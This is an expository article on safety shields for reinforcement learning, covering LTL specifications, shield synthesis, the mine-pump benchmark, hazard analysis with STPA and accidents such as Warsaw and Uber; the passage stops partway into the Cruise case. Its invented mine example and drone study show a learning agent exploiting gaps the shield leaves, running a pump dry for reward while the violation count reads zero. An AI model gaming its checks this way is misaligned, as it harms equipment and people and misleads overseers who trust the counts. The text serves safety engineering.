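# Incomplete and mistaken safety specifications in shielded reinforcement learning

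## What a shield guarantees and what it takes from the specification

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. It has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them may do harm. Engineers can penalize harmful actions to make them rarer, but penalties do not guarantee that the agent will never take one, even after training.

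A shield is a component that runs alongside the agent and stops it from taking actions that would break a formal safety rule. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a safety specification, which formally states which behaviours to forbid, and a model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action. Roderick Bloem and others proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, which are hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents, and most later work on shielded reinforcement learning builds on its construction.

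### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions allowed in the current state. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, using a safe alternative such as braking or the next safe action in the agent's ranking.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but during training the agent can propose one action and receive the reward for another. To address this, Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalizing the unsafe proposal or crediting it with the reward the replacement earned. If unsafe proposals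 are credited this way, the agent may well finish training with a policy full of them, since the shield always corrected them without a penalty. Penalizing them doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

Errors in the specification have the same effect wherever the shield is placed. Both kinds of shield apply the same test to the same action, so both allow an action that the specification wrongly classifies as safe.

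### Formulas over traces

Most shields take their specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Such a sequence is a trace. The building blocks are propositions, which are true or false in each state. For a controller that pumps water out of a mine, three will do: `highwater`, `methane` and `pump` (the pump is on). LTL adds operators that refer to time:

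- **X** means "at the next step". `X pump` holds at the start of the trace *off, on, off*, because the pump is on at the second step.
- **G** means "always". `G ¬methane` holds on a trace in which the air stays clear forever. It fails on *clear, clear, methane*, whatever comes afterwards.
- **F** means "eventually". `F ¬highwater` holds on *high, high, low*, because the water has dropped by the third step.
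- **U** means "until". `highwater U pump` requires the pump to come on at some point and the water to be high at every step before that. It holds on *high and off, high and off, low and on*. It fails on *high and off, low and off, low and on*, where the water drops too early.

Nesting temporal operators gives useful rules. The formula `highwater → X pump` requires that if the water is high at the first step of a trace, the pump is on at the next step. `G(highwater → X pump)` applies the same requirement at every step.

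Properties of this kind fall into two classes. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair it. Safety properties include invariants, such as a tank never holding less than one litre, and timed rules, such as a valve staying open for at least three seconds after opening. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a drone reaches its destination. No finite trace can show that this property is violated, because the drone may still arrive later.

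Shields mainly enforce safety properties. For a liveness property, blocking actions can at most keep the goal within reach, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. Whether the drone ever arrives still depends on the agent.

### Computing the shield

A shield that blocks only the actions that immediately break the formula will usually act too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. The computation therefore has to look ahead, which it does by working backwards from violations of the formula.

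First a program translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the trace and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. The program combines this automaton with the model of the environment. Each combined state records where the system is and how much of the rule is still pending, and it is *unsafe* if it contains the error state. The agent and the environment play a game on these combined states. In state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, then the environment picks any response *e* that the model permits. The state, action and response determine the next state δ(*s*, *a*, *e*). The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

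Write D₀ for the set of unsafe states. Each round adds the states from which the environment can force a state already in the set:

D₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = Dᵢ ∪ { *s* : for every action *a* there is a response *e* with δ(*s*, *a*, *e*) in Dᵢ }

Because there are finitely many states, some round eventually adds no new ones, and the computation stops at this fixpoint. The states that were never added form the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action in state *s* exactly when every possible response by the environment leads to a state in W.

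*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the rounds with a drone on a grid of buildings. In one cell, diagonally below a building, a wind from the southwest can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The first round therefore marks that cell as dangerous, although no collision has happened there. The second and third rounds mark cells further back.

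The computation can produce limits that the specification doesn't state. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres, raising the level from 94 to the forbidden 100. The game used to compute this shield had 602 states, and the synthesis took less than a second.

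When almost every action carries a tiny chance of disaster, a shield that guards against the worst case can leave the agent with no allowed action. Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if its risk stays under a threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no such shield can both keep the total risk under the threshold and leave every safe policy alone. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the specification tolerates disaster with probability 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield's decision depends only on the state the agent actually reached, so it cannot distinguish between the two policies. Absolute shields,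 such as the one used for the mine pump, avoid this problem.

### The mine pump

The mine pump is an old test case for controller synthesis. Water seeps into a mine and a pump removes it, but a running pump may ignite methane. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the following specification for it. (GR(1) is a fragment of LTL in which every specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system.)

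```
guarantee 1:   G(highwater → X pump)
guarantee 2:   G(methane → X ¬pump)
assumption 1:  G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater)
assumption 2:  G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)
```

The guarantees require the pump to be on one step after high water and off one step after methane. The operator Y in the first assumption looks one step back, so the assumption means that two successive pumping steps end high water. The second assumption rules out high water and methane at the same moment. Georgescu and colleagues adopted it "for simplicity".

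Together these lines fix what the shield allows at the next step:

| High water now | Methane now | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | on or off |
| yes | no | on |
| no | yes | off |
| yes | yes | undefined |

The agent has a choice only in the first row. In the simulated mine, the electricity tariff switches between 1 and 4, so the agent can use that choice to save money by pumping early while power is cheap. A fixed controller that turns the pump off whenever neither signal is present satisfies the same formulas but misses this saving.

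In the last row, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. Deployed software will still do something in that state, but the specification does not determine what.

The backward computation shows how much hangs on assumption 2. Delete it, and the first round marks the state with both signals as dangerous, since either setting of the pump breaks a guarantee. Later rounds then work back to every other state. Constant pumping can hold off high water for a while, but a single methane reading forces the pump off, and after that the two signals can arrive together. The winning region is empty and no shield exists. With the assumption in place, the environment can never produce the fatal combination, and every remaining state is safe. (When the combination does occur in operation, Georgescu and colleagues have a program rewrite the specification.)

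The hazard is flooding, but no formula mentions a flood. Guarantee 1 requires pumping, and only assumption 1 connects pumping to a falling water level. The assumption holds in the simulated mine because the water can stand at most eight units above the high-water mark, and the pump removes six units a step against an inflow of at most two, so two steps of pumping lower the level by at least eight. In a mine with a stronger inflow, the agent could satisfy guarantee 1 while the water rose.

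### The guarantee is a conditional

With the pieces in place, the guarantee of an absolute shield reads as follows. *If*

1. the real environment does only what the model permits,
2. the labelling function, which turns sensor readings or simulator states into true-or-false propositions, computes each proposition as the specification defines it,
3. the environment keeps the stated assumptions, and
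4. the system starts inside the winning region,

*then* no run of the shielded agent ever violates the formula.

The mathematics makes the guarantee conditional on the environment matching the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, a play also counts as safe once the environment has done something that the model excludes. They chose this deliberately, since a shield need only work in environments that match its model. Their correctness proof therefore shows that the system can break the specification only after the environment has departed from the model. The proof does not cover what the shield does after that.

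Georgescu and colleagues measured what happens when the third condition fails. They trained agents in a simulated mine where the two signals never coincided, then tested them in one where they sometimes did. One of their fixed shields enforced both guarantees where possible and let the agent's own action through where they conflicted. The agent with this shield succeeded in every training episode and no test episode, judged against a relaxed pair of guarantees that requires pumping only when there is no methane. The shield and the formulas were the same in training and testing. The exact figures matter little because the mine is a toy environment and the experiment used ten training seeds, but the drop from complete success to complete failure is what one would expect when a guarantee's condition no longer holds.

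Meeting the second condition still leaves another gap, because the theorem directly covers only a sequence of labels and actions, not the water or gas itself. Suppose the specification defines `methane` as a high reading on one sensor near the pump. A labelling function that correctly reports when this reading is high meets the condition, and the guarantee holds even if gas is collecting somewhere else.

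Current tools make the division of labour easy to see. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Python library that computes a shield in a few lines of code. The user supplies a model, a property, a risk threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. In their example the property asks for the minimal probability of reaching a state labelled `unsafe` within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. The library does all the rest. But which states carry the label `unsafe` is a matter for whoever writes the model, and the software has no means of checking that decision. (For a family of grid worlds, the library's authors generate the model automatically from the environment's definition. There the hazards, such as lava, are part of the game.)

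Some recent work does not need a model known in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the safety-relevant probabilities from sampled data, with a margin wide enough to contain the true values with high confidence. *RECREG* (2026) addresses the same problem with three variants, one of which learns no explicit model. These methods often give a statistical guarantee instead of an absolute one, and they still take the safety property as given.

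The guarantee is stated in terms of a model, a labelling function, assumptions, a starting state and a formula. It leaves out the intent, which is what the people responsible for the mine actually want to prevent. The computation cannot use the intent, because it may exist only in those people's heads. Könighofer and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of shielding: as with any formal method, "the problem must be well understood and articulated". They note that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the model wrongly represents a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

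### Where the formula and the intent disagree

A shield blocks the behaviours that its formula forbids, and these may differ from the behaviours that people want stopped. Where the two sets overlap, the shield does what people hoped for. Omissions are behaviours that people want stopped but the formula allows, so the shield permits them. The formula may also forbid behaviours that nobody asked to have stopped, and the shield then enforces needless bans.

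A single formula can both omit a needed restriction and impose a needless one. Georgescu and colleagues describe the second guarantee in prose as a requirement that the pump remain off when methane is present, but the formula, `G(methane → X ¬pump)`, forbids pumping one step *after* methane is present. If methane appears after a step with clear air, the formula allows the pump to run during the step in which it appears, which is an omission. If the methane is gone one step later, the formula still forbids pumping at that step, which the prose requirement does not. These errors may not matter if a time step lasts a tenth of a second, but the omission could be deadly if it lasts ten minutes, and the formula and proof are the same in either case.

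Here the specification mentions the hazard but draws its boundary in the wrong place, which is a case of *wrongly formalized intent*. An *omitted hazard* is one that the specification does not mention. One example comes from Seaquest, an Atari game that Alshiekh and colleagues used as a test. The player steers a submarine, picks up divers and has to avoid or destroy various objects. The specification has two rules. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The shielded agent never broke either rule, but it could still lose the submarine to one of those objects, because neither rule mentions them. This is reasonable in a video game, where the reward covers the remaining hazards, but a count of zero violations shows only that the agent followed the two rules.

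A shield's design makes it unlikely to catch hazards that its specification omits. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is minimally interfering, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation of the formula. This leaves the agent free to learn, but it also means that the shield must allow any behavior the formula fails to forbid.

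The agent will use whatever freedom the shield leaves it if doing so earns more reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package past buildings in a gusty wind. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a fairly high risk of a crash. With shields that tolerated a risk of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls. Only the shield that tolerated no risk made it go around. Flying between the buildings is the right behaviour if people meant to accept a risk of 0.05, but the drone will do the same if somebody picked that figure carelessly.

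Needless bans are also easier to notice than omissions. A needless ban tends to reduce reward or make the shield override the agent more often, and an engineer can find it by checking why the shield intervened. When an omission leads to harm, the shield has not intervened, and a violation counter that tests the same formula still reads zero.

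## Finding the hazards the specification has to name

A shield does not show when its specification omits a hazard, so people have to find the hazards before they compute the shield. The mine pump specification covers high water and methane but has no rule about low water. Running a pump without enough water can wreck it, because the water also cools the pump. Cavitation (vapour bubbles that form in a pump with too little water and damage it) and overheating are both keywords of Oberholzer's *Best practices for automation and control of mine dewatering systems* (2015), a dissertation on pumping in deep mines.

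### Running dry with zero violations

An invented example shows how a learning agent could exploit this gap. A day has 24 time steps, with the water levels, gas readings and electricity prices fixed in advance. In 6 steps, high water or methane in the previous step determines the pump's setting, and in the other 18 the shield allows either setting. Electricity is cheap in 8 of those 18 steps. The mine's managers want to pump while power is cheap, so they give the agent one point for each cheap step in which it pumps and deduct one for each expensive step in which it pumps. In 5 of the 8 cheap steps, the sump (the pit where the water collects) holds too little water for the pump.

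The best policy the shield permits pumps in all 8 cheap steps and none of the 10 expensive ones. It earns 8 points and runs the pump dry five times a day, with zero violations. More training won't help, because this policy is already optimal.

Georgescu and colleagues' agents had little reason to behave like this, since their simulator penalizes pumping and never rewards it. But the simulator would not have exposed the problem either, because it stops the water level at zero and adds no penalty for pumping from an empty sump. In real mines the incentive is plausible. *Automated control of mine dewatering pumps* (Smith, 2014) lists savings from load shifting, which means moving the pumping to hours when power costs less, among the benefits of automation. It also lists pump protection, which a reward that covers only the savings leaves out.

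To close the gap, an engineer can add a proposition `lowwater`, true when the sump holds too little water for the pump, and two lines:

```
guarantee 3:   G(lowwater → X ¬pump)
assumption 3:  G(¬highwater ∨ ¬lowwater)
```

The assumption looks too obvious to write down, but the synthesis program has no information that the two propositions describe the same sump. Without assumption 3, the environment in the game could make both true at once. Guarantees 1 and 3 would then conflict, and the winning region would be empty, just as it is without assumption 2. The new table of permitted actions is:

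| High water now | Low water now | Methane now | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | on or off |
| no | yes | no | off |
| yes | no | no | on |
| no | no | yes | off |
| no | yes | yes | off |
| yes | no | yes | undefined |
| yes | yes | yes or no | undefined |

In the second row, the agent loses its choice. If `lowwater` is true one step before each of the five dry steps, the agent can pump in only three cheap steps, so it earns 3 points and never runs the pump dry. An engineer who watches only the reward and the violation count would see the new rule as a pure loss, because the reward fell from 8 to 3 and the violations stayed at zero.

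The repair is harder with the numbers from the simulated mine, where the pump removes 6 units of water a step and the high-water mark is at 10. If the water stands at 11 with the pump running and nothing flowing in, 5 units are left one step later. Guarantee 1 still requires the pump to run at that point, because the water was high a step earlier, so the pump would have to remove more water than the sump holds. No definition of `lowwater` can prevent this without contradicting guarantee 1. Somebody would have to raise the high-water mark or rewrite the guarantee.

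### How the low-water sensor disappeared

The first description of the mine pump already included a stop at low water. *CONIC* (Kramer, Magee and colleagues, 1983), from a project funded by Britain's National Coal Board, used the pump as the running example for a distributed control system. The pump starts when a high-water detector in the sump signals, and runs until a low-water detector does. The controller can report five states to the surface, including `methanestop` and `lowstop`. In a 2016 textbook, *Real-Time Software Design for Embedded Systems*, the pump still stops at low water.

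The low-water detector is missing from the version that Georgescu and colleagues used and from several other recent papers on formal requirements. The omission did little harm in much of that work. The fixed controller for the specification pumps only in the step after high water, when the sump still holds some water. *DCSYNTH* (2019), which presents a tool for synthesizing controllers, goes further and requires the pump to be off whenever the water is not high.

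Low water starts to matter when a shield leaves a learning agent free to pump early. Anyone who bases a shield on a well-known benchmark therefore has to ask which hazards the old controller avoided only because it never did anything unusual.

Engineers have to simplify the model somewhat, because every additional proposition doubles the number of possible combinations (3 propositions give 8, and 10 give 1,024) and the shield computation has to work through the resulting states. They therefore keep only the features they consider relevant to safety. Georgescu and colleagues criticize earlier shielding work for treating such hand-made models as complete, but their own repair program starts only when the environment breaks a stated assumption. Running dry breaks none of the original assumptions, so it would never trigger a repair.

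The monitoring station in the 1983 system measured carbon monoxide and airflow as well as methane. Leaving carbon monoxide out of the pump's rules is easy to justify, since running the pump does not make the gas more dangerous. Whether to leave out airflow is less clear, because methane collects where ventilation is weak, and a drop in airflow might warn of the gas before the methane sensor does. Including or omitting it can be right, but a later reviewer can check the decision only if somebody wrote down the reason.

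### An omission in a deployed system

The mine pump and Seaquest experiments ran in simulation, where an omitted hazard hurts nobody. A deployed system without a shield provides a fatal example. On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

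The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The missing provision was one of several causes. The Board named the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors.

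Uber's engineers knew that cars can hit pedestrians, but their design did not account for pedestrians crossing where there is no crosswalk. A shield would not have helped if its model had put pedestrians only at crosswalks, because driving on would have counted as safe everywhere else. A hazard list that includes "collision with a pedestrian" can therefore look complete and still omit the situation that leads to a fatal collision.

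### Prescribing a means and forgetting the outcome

A specification can omit a hazard even when the people writing it had that hazard in mind. They may want to prevent a flood, know that pumping prevents floods, and write a rule about pumping instead. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) defines a goal named "No Flooding" as turning the pump on when the water is high. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) gives avoiding a flood as the main goal and then provides rules for the pump. *ACoRe* (2023) points out that water which stays high for a while may flood the mine, but its two goals also concern only when the pump should be on or off.

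The difference matters once the pump breaks. Suppose the motor burns out, and `pump` records the command that the controller sends:

| Step | Water | Command | Guarantee 1 | Assumption 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | off | kept | kept |
| 2 | high | on | kept | kept |
| 3 | high | on | kept | kept |
| 4 | high | on | kept | broken |

The water should no longer be high after two pumping steps, but it is still high at step 4, so the environment violates assumption 1. The controller satisfies guarantee 1 at every step and will continue to satisfy it as the mine floods.

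The repair program that Georgescu and colleagues built would notice the broken assumption, because it monitors all the assumptions that a finite run can break. It would then pause the agent and weaken the assumption to fit what happened. Next it would check whether a controller can still keep the guarantees. One can, since nothing prevents a controller from sending "on" after high water, whether or not any water moves. By the steps of the published procedure, then, the program would issue a new shield with the same guarantees, and the agent would resume sending commands to a dead pump. (An engineer who read the program's log would at least see which assumption it had changed.)

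Georgescu and colleagues also tried a version that refers to the outcome, requiring that high water always eventually clears. The same broken assumption would then make the specification unenforceable, which is a much more useful warning, but the procedure would respond by weakening the guarantees. The requirement also sets no deadline, so a mine could flood and drain again without violating it.

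Other versions set a limit, such as the objective in *DCSYNTH* that the water never stays high for more than a given number of cycles. *Formalizing Timing Diagram Requirements in Discrete Duration Calulus* (2017) introduces a separate variable for a dangerous water level and requires that the water never reaches it. In LTL, this requirement would be `G ¬flood`, where `flood` means that the water has reached that level.

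Rules about means can be easier to enforce. The agent controls the pump directly, so a shield can enforce a pumping rule with no knowledge of hydraulics, whereas a shield for `G ¬flood` needs a model of how the water responds. The 2017 paper therefore assumes how many cycles the water takes to go from high to dangerous, and how many cycles of pumping bring it down again. Writing these numbers down is extra work, but a mining engineer can then compare them with the actual mine. Whether the pumping rule prevents a flood depends on the same facts, but the rule leaves most of them unstated.

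Neither kind of rule can prevent a flood if the pump's motor burns out, since the shield can only turn the pump on or off. But with `G ¬flood` in the specification, the violation counter would register the flood, and anyone reviewing the specification beforehand would have a reason to ask what happens if the pump fails. The 2017 version also requires an alarm to sound within a set number of cycles once the water is dangerous. It makes sense to include both the pumping rule, which the shield can enforce, and the flood rule, which shows whether pumping was enough.

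### Working from losses to rules

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems where controllers give commands to a physical process. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to using it on real projects. *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems* (Kim and Lundteigen, 2018) gives the method's premise as the view that accidents are a problem of control and not of failure. The dry-running pump fits this view, because it ran with no water in it even though the motor, the sensors, the agent and the shield all worked as their designers intended.

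Thomas (2020) divides the analysis into four steps. The first is to define its purpose by listing the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, and by setting the boundary of the system. For the mine, the losses might be injury or death, a flooded mine and a ruined pump. The corresponding hazards are water above the danger level, a pump running in explosive gas, and a pump running with too little water. Counting a ruined pump as a loss puts low water on the list of hazards. Analysts who listed only deaths might well have missed it.

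The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. In the shielded mine, the agent proposes a setting, the shield passes or replaces it, and the motor acts on the result. Sensor readings go through the labelling function to the shield. The diagram should show the shield as a separate controller, because its overrides are commands too and can do harm. For the 1983 system, the diagram would also include the operators at the surface, who had to enable the pump, and the separate station that sent methane readings over a network that could fail.

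In the third step the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four ways:

| Way a command can be unsafe | For the command "pump on" | Rule in the original specification |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The pump stays off while the water is high | Guarantee 1 |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The pump runs in methane | Guarantee 2, one step late |
| | The pump runs with too little water | None |
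| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The pump starts long after the water became high | Guarantee 1 |
| | The pump restarts too soon after a stop | None |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump stops while the water is still high | Guarantee 1 |
| | The pump keeps running after the sump is empty | None |

The analysts turn each entry into a constraint by forbidding what it describes. "The pump runs with too little water" becomes "the pump must not run with too little water", which leads to guarantee 3. The entry on restarting comes from the 2016 textbook, where the pump can't restart until five minutes after it stops. That constraint would conflict with guarantee 1 whenever the water became high during those five minutes. Somebody who understands both the motor and the mine would have to decide which rule takes priority.

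In a Japanese note on the method, 向山 (2025) warns that simply looking at the diagram and thinking of accidents tends to bias the analysis and can leave large gaps. Going through a template is comparatively mechanical, so the result has some claim to coverage and is easier to explain to others. 向山 allows analysts to drop an unsafe command that plainly cannot occur in practice if they record why. If the simplified mine pump specification had included the comment "no low-water rule, because the controller pumps only after high water", anyone building a shield from it would have seen that the reason no longer applied.

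The fourth step is to work out scenarios, the ways a loss could happen. For an ordinary controller, analysts look for reasons it would give an unsafe command, such as a programming error or a wrong reading. For a learning agent, they can simply assume that it will eventually take any permitted action that increases its reward, and so expect every case marked "None" in the table to occur.

Scenarios also cover correct commands that have no effect, as with the burnt-out motor. Another failure they cover is a water sensor that stops responding. LaFHIS, a software engineering laboratory in Buenos Aires, models this case in *Mine Pump (Failure Detection Subsytem)*. A watchdog program regularly sends the sensor a request and records a fault if no acknowledgement has arrived by the next cycle. The property to verify is that a remote operator learns of the failure before a deadline. No rule about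 when to run the pump could replace this check, because a shield with a dead sensor keeps applying its rules to whatever reading it has.

This last step depends most on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

### Other ways to search

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. On the mine pump, they would find the burnt-out motor and the dead sensor almost at once, probably faster than with STPA. They are less likely to find the agent that runs a working pump dry to collect a reward, because no part has failed.

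In guideword methods such as HAZOP (hazard and operability study), analysts start with physical quantities and combine each one with words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Applying "less" to the water level reveals the empty sump, and applying "more" reveals the flood. A restart that comes too soon is harder to find this way unless the analysts also use words for timing.

STPA has a practical advantage for shields because its results are already constraints on commands, and a shield can block commands. FMEA mostly finds faults that need a repair, a spare part or an alarm, but it is still useful for the specification because each of those faults can break an assumption. It would be difficult to compare the methods by the number of hazards they find, since one analyst may list "the pump runs with too little water" as a single hazard and another may list it as three.

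Programs can also extract rules from existing systems. *Specification* (Rozier, 2016), a paper on where formal specifications come from, reviews several techniques for doing this. One is to observe a system in operation and look for patterns that always hold. Its weakness, Rozier notes, is that the result depends heavily on which runs the program observed. For example, if a mine's old controller always stopped the pump at low water, its log would not show the pump running dry. The program might extract the rule "the pump is off at low water" from that log, but also many other patterns, such as "the pump is off whenever the water is not high", which would forbid the early pumping that the agent is there to do. Somebody still has to decide which of these patterns are needed for safety.

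Analysts cannot tell from any of these methods when they have finished. Rozier describes how to know when one is "done" extracting specifications as a largely open question. Automated coverage measures check whether a set of formulas accounts for all of a system's behaviours, but they work on the model that the engineers supply. If that model has no variable for low water, full coverage is possible without any rule against running dry.

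## Defining the propositions the formulas are built from

An engineer who has found a hazard and named it still has to define when the proposition, such as `methane`, is true. Even if the formula is right and the shield enforces it at every step, the pump can run in explosive gas if the program that computes `methane` wrongly returns false.

Georgescu and colleagues label the state of the simulated mine with one function, which sets `highwater` and `methane`, and the agent's action with another, which sets `pump`. The shield's decisions depend only on these labels and its record of the run so far. If two states get the same labels after the same history, the shield allows the same actions in both, even if one is harmless and the other deadly. `highwater` and `methane` sort the countless physical states of a real mine into only four groups, and no formula over those two propositions can separate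 states within a group.

The published specification gives no concentration at which `methane` becomes true. A simulation does not need one, but anyone using the formula in a real mine has to choose what to measure, where to set the limit and how often to take a reading.

### Three ways to get `methane` wrong

All the mine measurements in this part are invented for illustration.

Methane is lighter than air and tends to gather under the roof. Suppose the sensor hangs beside the pump, one metre above the floor, and reads 0.4 per cent, while the air under the roof, where the pump's electrical switch sits, holds 6 per cent. Methane can explode at roughly 5 to 15 per cent, so a spark from the switch could ignite it. The label matches the sensor's reading but doesn't reflect the dangerous concentration at the switch.

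Now suppose the engineer moves the sensor up to the switch and sets the limit at 5 per cent, because methane doesn't explode below that. The sensor can read up to 0.5 percentage points too low. The software takes one reading a minute, the gas can rise by 0.75 points a minute, and guarantee 2 turns the pump off one step after `methane` becomes true. A reading just under 5 can then mean almost 5.5 per cent in the air. The label becomes true a minute later and the pump stops a minute after that, by which time the concentration may be close to 7 per cent. To stop the pump in time, the engineer has to subtract the sensor error and two minutes of rising gas:

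limit = 5 − 0.5 − 2 × 0.75 = 3 per cent

A much lower limit isn't necessarily safer. If the air in this mine always holds 0.3 per cent methane and the limit is 0.2, `methane` is always true and guarantee 2 keeps the pump off permanently. As soon as the water is high, the mine is in the state that assumption 2 rules out. The engineer has made that assumption false by changing a limit in the labelling function, without changing the assumption itself.

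The calculation also relies on the gas rising slowly. Suppose a crack in the rock releases a burst that surrounds the switch with 6 per cent methane for 45 seconds. If the burst falls between two readings, the software records clear air both times. The trace then contains no methane, so it satisfies guarantee 2 whatever the pump does. If the software takes a reading every 60 seconds and the burst starts at a random moment, the software misses the burst with probability 1 − 45/60, or one time in four. It misses a 12-second burst four times in five.

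A reading every 10 seconds would catch both bursts, but if the engineer shortens the time step to match, every X in the formulas refers to a shorter delay. A sensor that holds its highest value until the software next reads it would catch every burst without changing the step, though the pump may already have been running in the gas by the time of that reading.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest modelling sensors as devices that fail with some probability, since ignoring failures is too optimistic and assuming they always happen is too pessimistic. That helps when a sensor breaks at random, but it would not help in any of these examples, because each sensor works within its tolerance and the error will recur whenever the situation does.

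### "On the ground" in Warsaw

Two accidents show what a badly fitting definition can do outside a simulator. Both involved safeguards that engineers had built into a vehicle, though neither safeguard was a reinforcement learning shield.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The details below come from the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed and put online.

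An airliner slows down after landing with its wheel brakes, with reverse thrust from the engines, and with spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Spoilers at full angle or reverse thrust could be disastrous in flight, so the A320's software locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. As a formula, the rule for the spoilers would be `G(¬onground → ¬spoilers)`, and it is hard to object to. The software had to compute `onground` from the landing gear:

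- For the spoilers, it required either that the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or that the wheels on both main legs were turning at more than 72 knots.
- For reverse thrust, it required compressed shock absorbers on both main legs.

Aircraft that landed earlier had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down well before the left.

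| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main wheels touch down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main wheels touch down |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers reach full angle |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The aircraft ran along the runway for nine seconds while its software classified it as airborne. The crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel rotation, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, the captain and one passenger died, and 51 others were seriously injured.

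Without the delay, the aircraft might have stopped on the runway. The accident report gives an average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared during the roll. At that rate, an aircraft braking from first contact at 170 knots needs about 1,820 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres of runway were left. This rough calculation ignores the time the spoilers and reversers need to deploy, so it doesn't prove that the aircraft would have stopped.

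The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, the aircraft touched down too far along the runway, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. The investigators added that the design had limited the crew's use of the brakes.

The definition used load on the wheels as a stand-in for being on the ground, but a fast aircraft's wings still carry much of its weight after the wheels touch. The two shock absorbers together needed a load of 12,600 kg, about a fifth of this aircraft's weight, and the investigators found that they could compress fully only once the speed had dropped to about 136 knots. The aircraft therefore took longer to meet the definition after a faster landing, when the crew needs the brakes most.

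The designers had reasons for a strict test. If one compressed leg had been enough, the spoilers could have opened nine seconds earlier in Warsaw, but they could also open when an aircraft touches one wheel down and bounces back into the air. Making one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely, so someone has to compare the harm each would do. A needless ban often only reduces a learning agent's reward, but it can do more harm when the banned action is braking, as it was in Warsaw.

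### "Side impact" in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

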